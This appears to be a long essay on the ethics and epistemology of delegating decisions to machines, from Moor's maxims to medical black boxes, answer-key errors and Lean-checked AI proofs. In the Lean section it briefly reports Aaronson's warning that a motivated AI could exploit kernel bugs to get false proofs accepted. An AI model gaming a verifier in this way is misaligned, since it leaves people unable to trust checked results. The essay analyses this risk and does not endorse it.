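Moor considers three rules that might forbid people from using a machine even if it has passed every test, and rejects all of them as "dubious maxims".

People's wish to make a decision themselves is some reason not to give it to a computer, but it does not justify the proposed rule that computers should never make decisions humans want to make. People would dislike having a computer tell them which shoe to put on first, even if it were competent. However, if a computer could diagnose illness so much better than doctors that it saved many lives, the doctors' wish to do it themselves would not be a good enough reason to refuse.

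Another proposed rule forbids computers to make decisions that humans can make more competently. Moor answers that some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space flights, is so boring or dangerous that it could be right to accept slightly worse decisions to spare people from it. Leibniz wanted to free astronomers from arithmetic for a similar reason, though he did not expect them to accept worse answers.

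The last of the three is that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. Moor calls this the most reasonable, but asks the reader to imagine that computers drive cars with far fewer deaths than people do, and that accidents rise sharply whenever a passenger takes over. The case for removing the override would then be persuasive.

These counterexamples show that the maxims have exceptions. They do less to show that the maxims have no moral weight, since each describes a case where deaths or misery outweigh the maxim. Purves and colleagues don't propose the blanket ban that Moor's argument defeats. They could agree with him about every case and still say that something regrettable remains when a machine decides who dies.

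Moor does accept one prohibition, which is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or which of them take priority. People judge every other decision by whether it serves goals like life, happiness, truth and the relief of suffering, and they have no further goals by which to judge those. A computer with authority over them might promote the welfare of computers at the expense of people. Moor thought the ban would exclude computers from few decisions, because basic values "remain fairly constant" and people rarely decide to change them. Six years later, Moor (1985) wrote that computers let people act in new ways, that new values emerge as a result, and that old values have to be reconsidered. If so, the forbidden decisions come up more often than Moor first supposed.

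### Can anyone keep values out of the machine?

Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that nobody could observe Moor's limit, because of what values are and how they are intertwined with computer decisions. A small calculation makes the objection concrete. Let $p$ be the probability that a shadow on a lung is malignant, $M$ the harm of missing a cancer and $B$ the harm of a needless biopsy. Doing the biopsy reduces the expected harm when

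$$pM > (1-p)B, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{B}{B+M}.$$

If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, the hospital should biopsy when the probability of cancer is above 0.1. If the two are equally bad, it should biopsy only above 0.5. A patient whose scan indicates a probability of 0.3 would therefore get a biopsy under the first weighting but not the second, and no medical fact determines which weighting is right. When a machine recommends a biopsy, it applies a weighting between prolonging life and avoiding suffering, both of which are on Moor's list of basic values.

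Moor could reply that people should choose $M$ and $B$ and leave only the arithmetic to the machine. That is good practice when a program takes these two numbers as inputs. But the people who train a network may fix the ratio without noticing, through the measure of error they pick or the scans they include. The output of the language model that favored radiotherapy over surgery depended on the weight given to the danger of an operation against the chance that the cancer would return, and probably nobody specified that weight. Moor's limit rules out much of the decision making he wanted to leave open if it forbids machines to apply any priority that no person chose, but it permits almost everything if it only bars them from explicitly setting new ultimate goals. The limit is more useful as a requirement that the people who use the machine be able to say what priorities it applies and to change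 them.

Johnson and Verdicchio reject the common idea that engineers can embed values in AI. They take values to be the things people consider important, and argue that a program cannot contain them. On their view, the ratio in the classifier results from what some people at the company or the hospital cared about or neglected to think about.

Some philosophers go further and deny that calculation ever replaces judgment. Before a machine can calculate anything, people have to judge what to count, which data to use and what the answer is for. A cook can follow a recipe that calls for a dash of salt, but anyone who builds an automatic baking machine must decide exactly how much salt to add, when to add it and where in the bowl. Those judgments are then fixed in the machine, which cannot adjust them when the dough looks wrong. On this account, Arendt's officials did exercise judgment, but they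 judged badly when they took their figures to be an adequate picture of the war.

This corrects the idea that a machine pushes human judgment aside. But it cannot by itself separate the troubling cases from the harmless ones, because the nurse's sum also depends on judgment. Somebody had to decide that an age of 75 should count double. Delegation changes who judges and when. A judge passes sentence after hearing the defendant, whereas the designers of a sentencing tool decided years earlier how much three previous convictions should count for every defendant. Their choice may be fairer than a tired judge's, because it treats like cases alike, or cruder, because they never met the defendant.

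### Four tests and four machines

If judgment and calculation differ morally, we should be able to say which feature makes the difference. Four candidates come from the arguments so far: whether the machine learned its rule, whether anyone can check the answer, whether people dispute the standard for a good answer, and whether the reasons must be someone's own. We can test these on a chess engine that proposes moves, software that works out a tax bill, the tumour classifier, and a tool that recommends prison terms. Most people would probably worry little about the chess engine and the tax software, more about the classifier, and most about the sentencing tool. A good criterion should either match that ordering or give people a reason to change it.

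| | Chess engine | Tax software | Tumour classifier | Sentencing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn its rule? | Largely, in the best current engines | No | Yes | Not always; it may add up points from a table |
| Can anyone check the answer? | Yes, over many games | Yes, line by line | Later, if a biopsy or the passing of time reveals the truth | Only a forecast of reoffending, not whether the sentence was just |
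| Do people dispute the standard? | No | Only in grey areas | Rarely about what cancer is, often about when to operate | Yes |
| Must the reasons be someone's own? | In a tournament | No | Not for the diagnosis | Plausibly |

Separating judgment from calculation by whether the machine learned its rule gives the worst results. This criterion groups the chess engine with the classifier, and it can group the sentencing tool with the tax software. Applying a printed table that adds four years for a previous conviction is strictly calculation, and any clerk can do it, but the table may still be harsh or unjust. Whether the rule was learned does matter for tracing mistakes. Weizenbaum thought that people could understand even huge computer systems if the systems modeled "very robust theories", as tax software models the tax code. A trained network need not embody any theory that its makers could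 state, so they have less idea where to look when it goes wrong.

Whether people can check the output is a better test, because it puts the tax software and the sentencing tool at opposite ends, with the classifier somewhere between. But it fits chess poorly, since often only a stronger engine can tell whether a single move is best, and this bothers no one. There is also a practical problem, which is that a machine's record can look clean only because its own advice decided which cases anyone checked. A court that detains everyone with a high score never finds out which of them would have stayed out of trouble, and a hospital that sends home everyone with a low score may not hear for years about the cancers it missed.

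Testing whether the standard for success is disputed singles out the sentencing tool more sharply than any other test. People disagree about what prison is for, so they don't agree on what would make a tool good at sentencing. The test also handles tax software reasonably well, because when it is debatable whether a spare room counts as an office, the software usually leaves the judgment to the user by asking them to tick a box. The test is weakest on the classifier, which it treats much like the chess engine as long as the classifier only reports a probability. If that seems wrong, the likely reason is that the classifier's errors, unlike bad chess moves, can kill people. Much of the worry about the classifier comes from the size of the possible harm and doubts about its reliability, and people would have the same worry about a dangerous calculation, such as the dose of a toxic drug.

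Another test is whose reasons a decision must rest on. A chess player can follow an engine when studying at home, but following it in a tournament is cheating, however good the moves are, because the point of the contest is for players to find the moves themselves. The machine and its output are the same in both settings, so the wrong can't lie in any property of the machine. Sentencing may resemble the tournament. If part of what a court does is to hold one person to account in the name of others, then somebody has to take responsibility for the reasons. The test has little bearing on the diagnostic classifier, since most patients want a correct diagnosis and don't mind whose it is. Moral testimony may be another case in which accepting someone else's conclusion is not enough.

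None of the four reproduces the expected ordering by itself, and people ordinarily use the word "judgment" without distinguishing among them. Reading medical scans and sentencing offenders both count as judgment as defined here, but they raise different problems. Handing over scan reading differs from handing over arithmetic mainly in how much evidence a hospital needs before it relies on the machine. Handing over sentencing arguably differs in kind, and the argument would apply to a pocket calculator as much as to a neural network if a court let the calculator's total determine the sentence.

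### What better machines would change

Several of these objections, such as ignorance of local circumstances and helplessness in unfamiliar situations, would disappear if machines improved enough. Weizenbaum himself relied partly on an objection of this sort. Just after saying that computers would "always and necessarily" decide on unacceptable bases, he wrote that "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", and so ought not now to give them tasks that need wisdom. The word "now" means that this claim could stop being true. It may still hold for some tasks, but anyone who repeats it in 2026 has to look at current systems, one task at a time, as Moor recommended.

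Other objections would hold even if machines made no mistakes. If Cantwell Smith is right about what mattering requires, more accuracy would not make anything matter to a machine. Nor would it enable a weapon to act for the right reasons, if Purves and colleagues are right about consciousness, or settle what punishment is for. *Bearing the Moral Weight*, a 2026 paper, argues that some decisions about life and liberty would be unjust if a machine made them, even if human experts agreed with them, because respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision.

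As machines improve, acting on these remaining objections does more harm. When a machine is less accurate than a judge, keeping the judge sacrifices no accuracy. But suppose a tool predicted far better than judges which defendants would commit violence if released before trial. A court that still left the decision to judges would jail some people it would have released had it followed the tool, and release others whose violence it would have prevented. The objection might be strong enough to justify that, but the court would have to defend its choice to those prisoners and victims.

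## Can a conclusion be justified if nobody can follow how it was reached?

A court can prefer a tool to its judges for its accuracy only if it can tell that the tool is more accurate. If nobody can follow the tool's reasoning, the court has to find this out another way, such as from a record of past results. People already rely on such records. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has made more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data suggest that a high fraction of them are very accurate. Beisbart thinks this record justifies us in believing the program's next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation.

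Other philosophers think that nobody is justified in believing a conclusion without some access to the steps that led to it, even if the machine has a good record. Defenders of computational reliabilism reply that signs of reliability from outside the machine can justify the belief.

### Access to the steps, or signs of reliability

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defines both positions. On the view he calls transparency, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if someone has shown how the algorithm reached it and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm really reached it that way. On computational reliabilism, the person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time and that people have specified, coded and maintained with the help of what Durán calls reliability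 indicators.

Computational reliabilism adapts Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who recognises a friend across the street is justified in believing that the friend is there, even though few people can explain how they recognise faces. Taken literally, the theory would also justify a radiologist in trusting a classifier chosen for its attractive packaging, as long as it happened to be reliable. But a hospital that has to defend its choice to patients needs evidence it can show them, which the indicators are meant to provide.

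Durán sorts the indicators into three kinds:

- *Technical performance* includes error rates, tests on unfamiliar data and the track record of the methods used.
- *Computer-based scientific practice* covers the expert knowledge and accepted theory that people build into the algorithm.
- *Social construction of reliability* covers debate, replication and the other ways in which a community comes to accept or reject results.

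Indicators can also count against a machine. Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses after inadequate testing. Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from doing harm.

In 2020, researchers used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. A defender of transparency would justify the choice with the system's own diagram, which linked the drug to proteins that help the virus enter cells. For Durán, the justification also includes the search method's success elsewhere, the medical theory built into the system and the debate that followed publication. In that debate, other doctors warned that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against viruses, especially in patients with poor immunity. The researchers largely accepted the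 warning, and further laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug. An opaque machine's conclusion is easier to assess when people understand its subject. The critics could question the choice of baricitinib without knowing how BenevolentAI had searched, because they knew how the drug acts in the body.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies computational reliabilism to medicine through an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff who can't follow its calculations may still be justified in believing that a dose is right. The evidence they need comes from comparing the program's results with known solutions and experimental data, and from checking that the results don't depend on a poor simplification in the model. It also comes from the past successes and failures of similar programs, and from the judgment of medical experts.

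Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency leads to a regress. Suppose a second program explains the classifier by colouring the parts of a scan that mattered most. The radiologist has a persuasive picture but no grounds for believing that it represents what the classifier did, unless somebody makes the explaining program transparent too. A system like MYCIN avoids the regress because a doctor could read its rules. With a large network, the obvious way to stop the regress is to test whether the explaining program is usually right, but then the justification still rests on reliability.

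Durán and Jongsma made their case less clear by writing that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues pointed out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) that this conflicts with the claim that computational reliabilism does not need transparency. Durán and Jongsma replied in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that their view does not require anyone to look inside the algorithm.

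### A face classifier and a century of aspirin

According to Durán, accuracy alone does not make an algorithm reliable. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people whom the police wanted or courts had convicted from people without convictions. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, the probability that a classifier ranks a random person from the first group above a random person from the second. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán, who reads the score as roughly 95 per cent accuracy, argues that it does not justify believing that a particular person is a criminal. Crime is a legal and social category, and Wu and Zhang had not connected their result with any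 accepted theory of why people commit crimes.

Another, simpler reason for doubt is that an algorithm can classify most people correctly and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. About two-fifths of the photographs showed wanted or convicted people, but suppose the police use the network in a town of 10,000 where only 1 person in 100 has a conviction. If it correctly classifies 95 per cent of each group, it would flag 95 of the 100 people with convictions and 495 of the 9,900 without. About 84 per cent of the people it flagged would have no conviction.

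Durán's objection would apply even if the network stayed accurate everywhere. That is harder to accept, because medicine has often had good results long before anyone could explain them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and nobody can yet fully explain why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that opacity alone is no reason to keep a machine out of medicine. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which advises physicians against straightforward uses of opaque systems, calls this the best objection to its own argument. Gaps in medical explanation are also common. According to *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, up to two-thirds of patients may get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms.

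London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can explain why an arch will bear a load, because the relevant theory is nearly complete. Medical theory is so incomplete that a careful test of whether a treatment works is often more trustworthy than an account of why it should. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory, which had led surgeons to harm their patients, was false.

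London therefore called a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate ones they can't. This matters in practice, since a tool that doctors refuse to use helps nobody, but it doesn't show that their preference is justified.

Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, while many algorithms change as they receive new data, and that how an algorithm works depends on people. A doctor also knows that a particular patient is getting aspirin because the patient is in pain and aspirin relieves pain. But if a program recommends chemotherapy for one patient and not for another with a similar tumour, the doctor doesn't know what made the difference. London could answer that a trial can compare patients whose doctors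 follow the program with patients whose doctors don't, much as trials compare drugs. He wanted regulators to limit each system to the tasks for which tests had established its accuracy. On his argument, a hospital doesn't need to understand how the program works, but it does need much better tests than most users would think to ask for.

Durán accepts that analysing data without any theory can justify a belief if the relevant scientists later test the result, for example in clinical trials. His view is close to London's.

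### What 3,000 correct answers license

Suppose a hospital tests a machine that says whether a scan shows cancer. It uses 3,000 independent cases with known answers, and the machine makes no errors. If its true error rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The hospital can ask how high $p$ could be before a clean result became less than 5 per cent likely:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

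Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The hospital can say with 95 per cent confidence that the machine errs in at most about 1 case in 1,000. The 95 per cent refers to the testing method. If the true error rate were higher, fewer than 1 in 20 tests of this size would find no errors.

The calculation assumes that future patients will resemble the ones in the test. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of new patients are of a kind the test did not include, perhaps because they have a metal implant, and that the machine errs on 20 per cent of them. The overall error rate could then reach

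$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.01095 \approx 1.1\%.$$

Among 10,000 patients, the machine could make about 110 errors, which is about eleven times the rate the hospital thought it had ruled out. Of these errors, 100 would fall on the 500 patients with implants. The test could not have revealed the 20 per cent error rate among them, because nobody in it had an implant.

If the hospital had drawn its 3,000 cases at random from its current patients, about 150 of them would have had implants, and the machine would have got about 30 of those wrong. So a hospital should test a machine on its own patients, even if the manufacturer can show many successes elsewhere. Testing a small group of patients separately can take many scans. To establish the 0.1 per cent limit for patients with implants alone, the hospital would need 3,000 such patients, with a correct result for every one, and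 it would have to scan about 60,000 people to find that many.

A clean record therefore gives good grounds for believing the next answer about a patient like those in the test, but the doctor can't tell from the record which patients are like them. An explanation of how the machine works might help. If engineers found that it relies on a texture that implants distort, the hospital could stop using it for patients with implants before it made a mistake.

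Knowing how a machine reached a conclusion can matter even when the conclusion is statistically correct. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a network that predicted the risk from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically correct because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the rating to send people with asthma home would have denied them the care that made the rating accurate. Testing the network on more cases from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the rating.

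Some protection is possible without an explanation. Engineers can add a program that flags scans unlike any in the test, and Durán and Jongsma accept a critic's suggestion that estimates of a system's uncertainty could be another sign of its reliability. Explanations can also do harm. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* warns that practitioners may put too much confidence in models that emphasise explainability, and seem less able to catch major errors when using such models.

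### Believing a result and acting on it

A doctor can have excellent grounds for believing a diagnosis without those grounds settling what to do about it. Véliz and colleagues give the example of a clinician who is justified in believing that a patient has cancer, but not thereby justified in giving chemotherapy. Durán and Jongsma agree, and hold that justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for acting. They describe an algorithm that predicts which premature babies will develop a dangerous infection. When it reports a raised risk, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and want to put safety first.

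Like the biopsy threshold, a program's recommendation can depend on values that nobody stated. Véliz and colleagues point out that neither doctor nor patient can question a chemotherapy program's hidden assumptions about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life. Durán and Jongsma blame this problem on a lack of choice rather than on opacity. They propose that the program rank several suitable treatments and that the doctor discuss the risks of each with the patient.

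A ranked list gives the patient more say, but the ranking still depends on how much weight the program gives each outcome. A patient who fears pain more than death might find the best option for them ranked fourth, or missing from the list. It would be safer for the program to report separately how each treatment is likely to affect survival, pain and side effects, and leave the ranking to the patient and doctor. The hospital can then test each prediction against what happens to patients, which it can't do with a claim that one treatment is best.

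### When the patients or the program change

A machine that was reliable when the hospital tested it may not stay reliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine a cancer program that has learned to rate doubtful scans as more serious when they come from one postcode, where a factory pollutes the area. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the program does not adjust and now overestimates the danger to people who live there. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused trouble. The patients recover, so each unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials, not the usual signs of reliability, would reveal the overtreatment.

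Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes more ordinary causes of such changes. A hospital may replace its records software, richer people may move into a poor district, or a celebrity's diagnosis may prompt thousands of people to ask for a test. Developers usually respond by retraining the program on newer data, but this creates another problem, which Hatherley calls update opacity: experts who inspect the program can't say why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

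Suppose a doctor enters a patient's details into a program and accepts its diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters the same details for a second patient, who is alike in every relevant way, and gets a different diagnosis. The newer version may be better on average but still be wrong about this patient. The doctor can't find out what changed, and an explanation of how the current version works wouldn't help, because it leaves out the earlier one.

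An update that makes a program more accurate can make its users less accurate. Suppose the old version got 10 cases in 1,000 wrong, and doctors had learned to recognise most of them. The new version corrects eight of those errors but makes six new ones, for a total of eight, and doctors have not yet learned to expect the six new ones. Hatherley cites experiments in which the joint performance of people and programs dropped sharply after an update and recovered only as users learned how the new version behaved.

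Human advisers also change their minds, and do not always say why. Hatherley replies that people can answer questions about the change, and that updating a program can affect millions of decisions at once. Language models can now also answer questions about their advice, so this reply depends on whether their answers accurately report what changed.

Update opacity does not refute computational reliabilism, but it means that a program's record applies only to the version that was tested. Strictly speaking, the 3,000 clean results are not evidence about a version released last night. A hospital could forbid unannounced updates, keep the 3,000 cases and run every new version on them before using it. This would catch many faults with little effort. It would miss new errors on patients with implants, because the test never included them, and over time the old cases would resemble the hospital's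 patients less.

### More reliable for whom?

When a doctor and a machine disagree, computational reliabilism seems to imply that we should side with whichever is more reliable. Hatherley objects that which one is more reliable can depend on the cases being compared. Suppose doctors misread 2 per cent of scans, whether or not the patient has an implant. The machine misreads only 1.1 per cent overall, but for patients with implants it errs ten times as often as the doctors. If the hospital knows this, it can give the implant scans to doctors and the rest to the machine, which reduces the overall error rate to about 0.2 per cent.

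Every patient belongs to many groups, though. A woman of 78 with an implant may also be a smoker whose scan came from a new type of scanner. The more closely a group resembles her, the fewer tested cases it contains, until she is the only member. No statistical rule identifies the right group, so doctors have to judge which differences are likely to matter. They can judge this better if they know something about how the machine works.

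Comparisons also need a correct standard. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, had been successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. That is plausible, but the disagreement shows that Watson made mistakes only if the local doctors were right.

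### When the answer key is wrong

In October 2026, a theoretical physics test showed what can happen when a machine is better than the people who mark its answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less, but physicists in neighbouring fields would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write its own programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. No model solved the remaining problem, which asked for the equation behind a given curve.

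Astra's score was lower at first, in the "late eighties" according to the physicist Suvrat Raju, one of the organisers, quoted in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026). When the organisers looked into the apparent mistakes, the models generated replies saying that the experts' answers were wrong. The organisers went back to the experts, who found subtle errors deep in their own calculations. In every case where an expert corrected a solution, Astra's original answer was right.

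Faulty marking had hidden the ability of other models too. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review six older tests. On the three that drew on public exercises, the reviewers blamed the models for only four of the 152 apparent failures they examined. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong answer keys or bad grading. One grading program gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key listed $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is equal.

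On four of the six tests, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which graders had rejected every attempt, so they would have missed any wrong answer that matched a wrong answer key. Chandra and colleagues likewise describe going back to the experts only about apparent errors. The correct answers to their problems are hard to reach by chance, but an expert and a machine could both copy the same mistaken formula from the same paper. The sample is also small. Even if the 50 problems were a random sample of such calculations, one error would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an error rate of up to about 9 per cent.

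Checking a machine against less accurate experts can make it look less accurate than it is. Suppose the machine gets 1 per cent of problems wrong and the experts get 10 per cent wrong, their errors are independent, and two wrong answers never match. Out of 1,000 problems, only the experts are wrong on 99, only the machine is wrong on 9, and both are wrong on 1. Their answers therefore differ on 109 problems. The machine is right in about nine out of ten of these disagreements, but scoring it against the experts' answers would put its accuracy at 89.1 per cent instead of 99 per cent.

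An examiner who knew these figures would be justified in betting on the machine every time, but would never catch any of its ten errors by always siding with it. It would be better to redo the calculation whenever the two disagree, as the physicists did. Their check worked even though they made more mistakes than Astra, because physics has a clear standard for such calculations and they could recognise an error once they looked again. A second look would do much less to settle whether a prison sentence was too long.

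Durán and Jongsma treated expert knowledge as a leading indicator, and wrote in 2021 that it had "found no equal in automated decision-making". That is no longer true for calculations like these. People can still check a stronger machine when checking is easier than doing the work, as it was with the Pentium's division, or when they can wait for a biopsy to show whether the machine was right. They can also compare it with a second machine, though two models that learned from the same papers may share mistakes, just as Thomas Nicely's two methods shared a faulty circuit.

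Without any of these checks, people have to infer that a machine that did well on problems they could check will also do well on problems they can't. Astra's 49 correct answers are good evidence about calculations that take an expert a day, but weaker evidence about a problem that would take ten years, because the harder problem may differ from the tested ones in ways that matter, as the patients with implants did.

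## What is missing when a machine's proof is certain but not understood?

Mathematicians can have a second, much simpler program check a machine's proof step by step, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read, so they don't have to judge it by the machine's record on easier problems. This check nearly settles whether the theorem is true, but leaves open whether people lose anything when none of them understands why it is true.

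### A month of computing

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to 1,834 cases, each a finite network of points and lines, and had a computer check them all. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) reports that the computer ran for more than a month and that nobody has yet found a proof that a person can check without one.

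The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that relying on a computer to prove a theorem made mathematics partly an experimental science. Mathematical knowledge was supposed to be a priori, or justified by reasoning alone. But to get from the computer's report to the theorem, Tymoczko thought, mathematicians also had to assume that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. Nobody can establish that by reasoning alone, just as nobody can establish that way that a thermometer works. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered that mathematics had always been empirical in some sense, so the computer had not changed what kind of knowledge it was.

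Tyler Burge's 1998 reply starts from human memory. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician remembers proving a smaller result that morning and carries on. She doesn't first test her memory, and the finished proof contains no premise about it. Burge held that people may rely on memory in this way as long as they have no reason to doubt it. He thought Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, because it carried out their own reasoning, only faster. At any moment they could in principle have said which case it had reached and what it was doing there. They had to test the machine before using it, but on Burge's account they inferred the theorem from its reasoning, not from the tests.

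This entitlement can lapse. By Burge's standard, a mathematician with a Pentium was entitled to rely on its divisions in the summer of 1994, although a few were wrong, and lost the entitlement on hearing that Thomas Nicely had discovered the errors. In practice, Tymoczko and Burge both ask mathematicians to do much the same thing, watch for signs of error. The difference between their views matters more for machines whose procedure nobody can follow. Burge imagines a mathematical genius whose explanations make no sense to anyone. A long run of successes would be good evidence for the genius's next theorem, but other people would not share the reasoning, so they would not have the kind of grounds that Appel and Haken had.

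Duede and Davey replace the genius with a neural network that has learned to tell which graphs, made of points joined by lines, can be coloured with four colours. It has never made a mistake, and within a minute it classifies all 1,834 cases as colourable. A computational reliabilist could believe the theorem because of that record. Duede and Davey agree that the record strongly supports the theorem, but deny that this amounts to mathematical knowledge, since nobody can say how the network evaluated even one case.

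Mathematicians have good reason to be this strict. A standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number gives too high an answer for every number anyone has tried. But John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the formula sometimes underestimates, and the first underestimate probably occurs near $10^{316}$.

### How a proof checker works

Some answers are easy to check no matter what produced them. Duede and Davey describe researchers who used a language model to search for large "cap sets". In this case, a cap set was a set of points with eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points added up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. The search found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Any two points determine the third that would break the rule, so checking the set takes one look-up for each pair, or about 131,000 in total. That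 would take a month by hand, but a short program that anybody can read does it almost instantly.

Duede and Davey extend this idea to proofs of any length. An opaque machine can write its proof in a formal language, and a program that people understand can check it. The checker gives people grounds to believe the theorem, however the machine found the proof.

Lean, the checker that mathematicians and AI companies used for the major results of 2026, works in this way. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A person writes the statement in Lean's language, where "even" means "equal to some whole number added to itself". Somebody, or some machine, then has to supply a whole number that gives $m + n$ when added to itself. If $m = a + a$ and $n = b + b$, the proof can offer $a + b$:

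$$m + n = (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b).$$

Lean expands this into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. For example, it checks whether $a + a$ may replace $m$, and whether an earlier theorem, already checked, allows this reordering of the sum. A proof that offered $a + a$ instead of $a + b$ would fail, no matter who wrote it.

So a person needs to trust only the kernel and the statement of the theorem. A fault in the programs that searched for the proof does no harm, because the kernel will reject any invalid step.

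A person still has to read the statement carefully. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Someone who forgot to type "positive" and asked a machine to look for a counterexample could get back $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$. The kernel would correctly accept it, but nobody would have learned anything about Fermat's theorem.

The kernel can also have bugs. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that past bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses. A person writing an honest proof would probably never stumble on such a bug, but a system that searches for anything the kernel accepts might. Running the proof through a second, independently written kernel gives the kind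 of protection Nicely got from a different chip. Still, Aaronson noted in November that nobody had needed to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, although several without one had failed.

### The proofs of 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can, under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI released a Lean proof and a manuscript in ordinary mathematical language.

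Four weeks later OpenAI released 372 more results on a single day. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that almost nobody had yet understood any of them. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, spent the evening with the paper and found it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She asked OpenAI's model Astra what one central construction was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced together the answer from passages all over the paper. She suspected that a more natural proof might still exist.

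Three more proofs followed in November, and all three passed the proof checker Lean. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) listed them by how well people had "digested" them.

Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with a great deal of help from AI, wrote a readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Alpöge and Buckmaster also proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. They followed a clear strategy of computing an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proving that an exact solution lies close to it. The paper still needed to be written up properly.

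Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used one of the company's internal models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis says, roughly, that primes are spread about as evenly as they would be if each number $x$ had an independent chance of $1/\ln x$ of being prime. The proof existed only as 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which would take more than six months to read nonstop at one line a second. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that members of the Lean community independently compiled the code and it passed. But *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that the person who released the proof does not fully understand it.

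In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song used a different division of labour with AI to produce a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees, which connect a given set of points using links with the lowest total weight. The algorithm runs in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the problem, without making random choices. Researchers had sought such a method for decades, but the best earlier one took slightly longer. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three as writing that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas. They kept the job of understanding the argument, which they verified carefully, then simplified and clarified.

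### Is a true theorem enough?

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the leading geometer William Thurston wrote that the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about the proof. He thought that people already believed the theorem and wanted to understand it. He compared them to beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for the list. On this view, mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and theorems are only part of how they do it.

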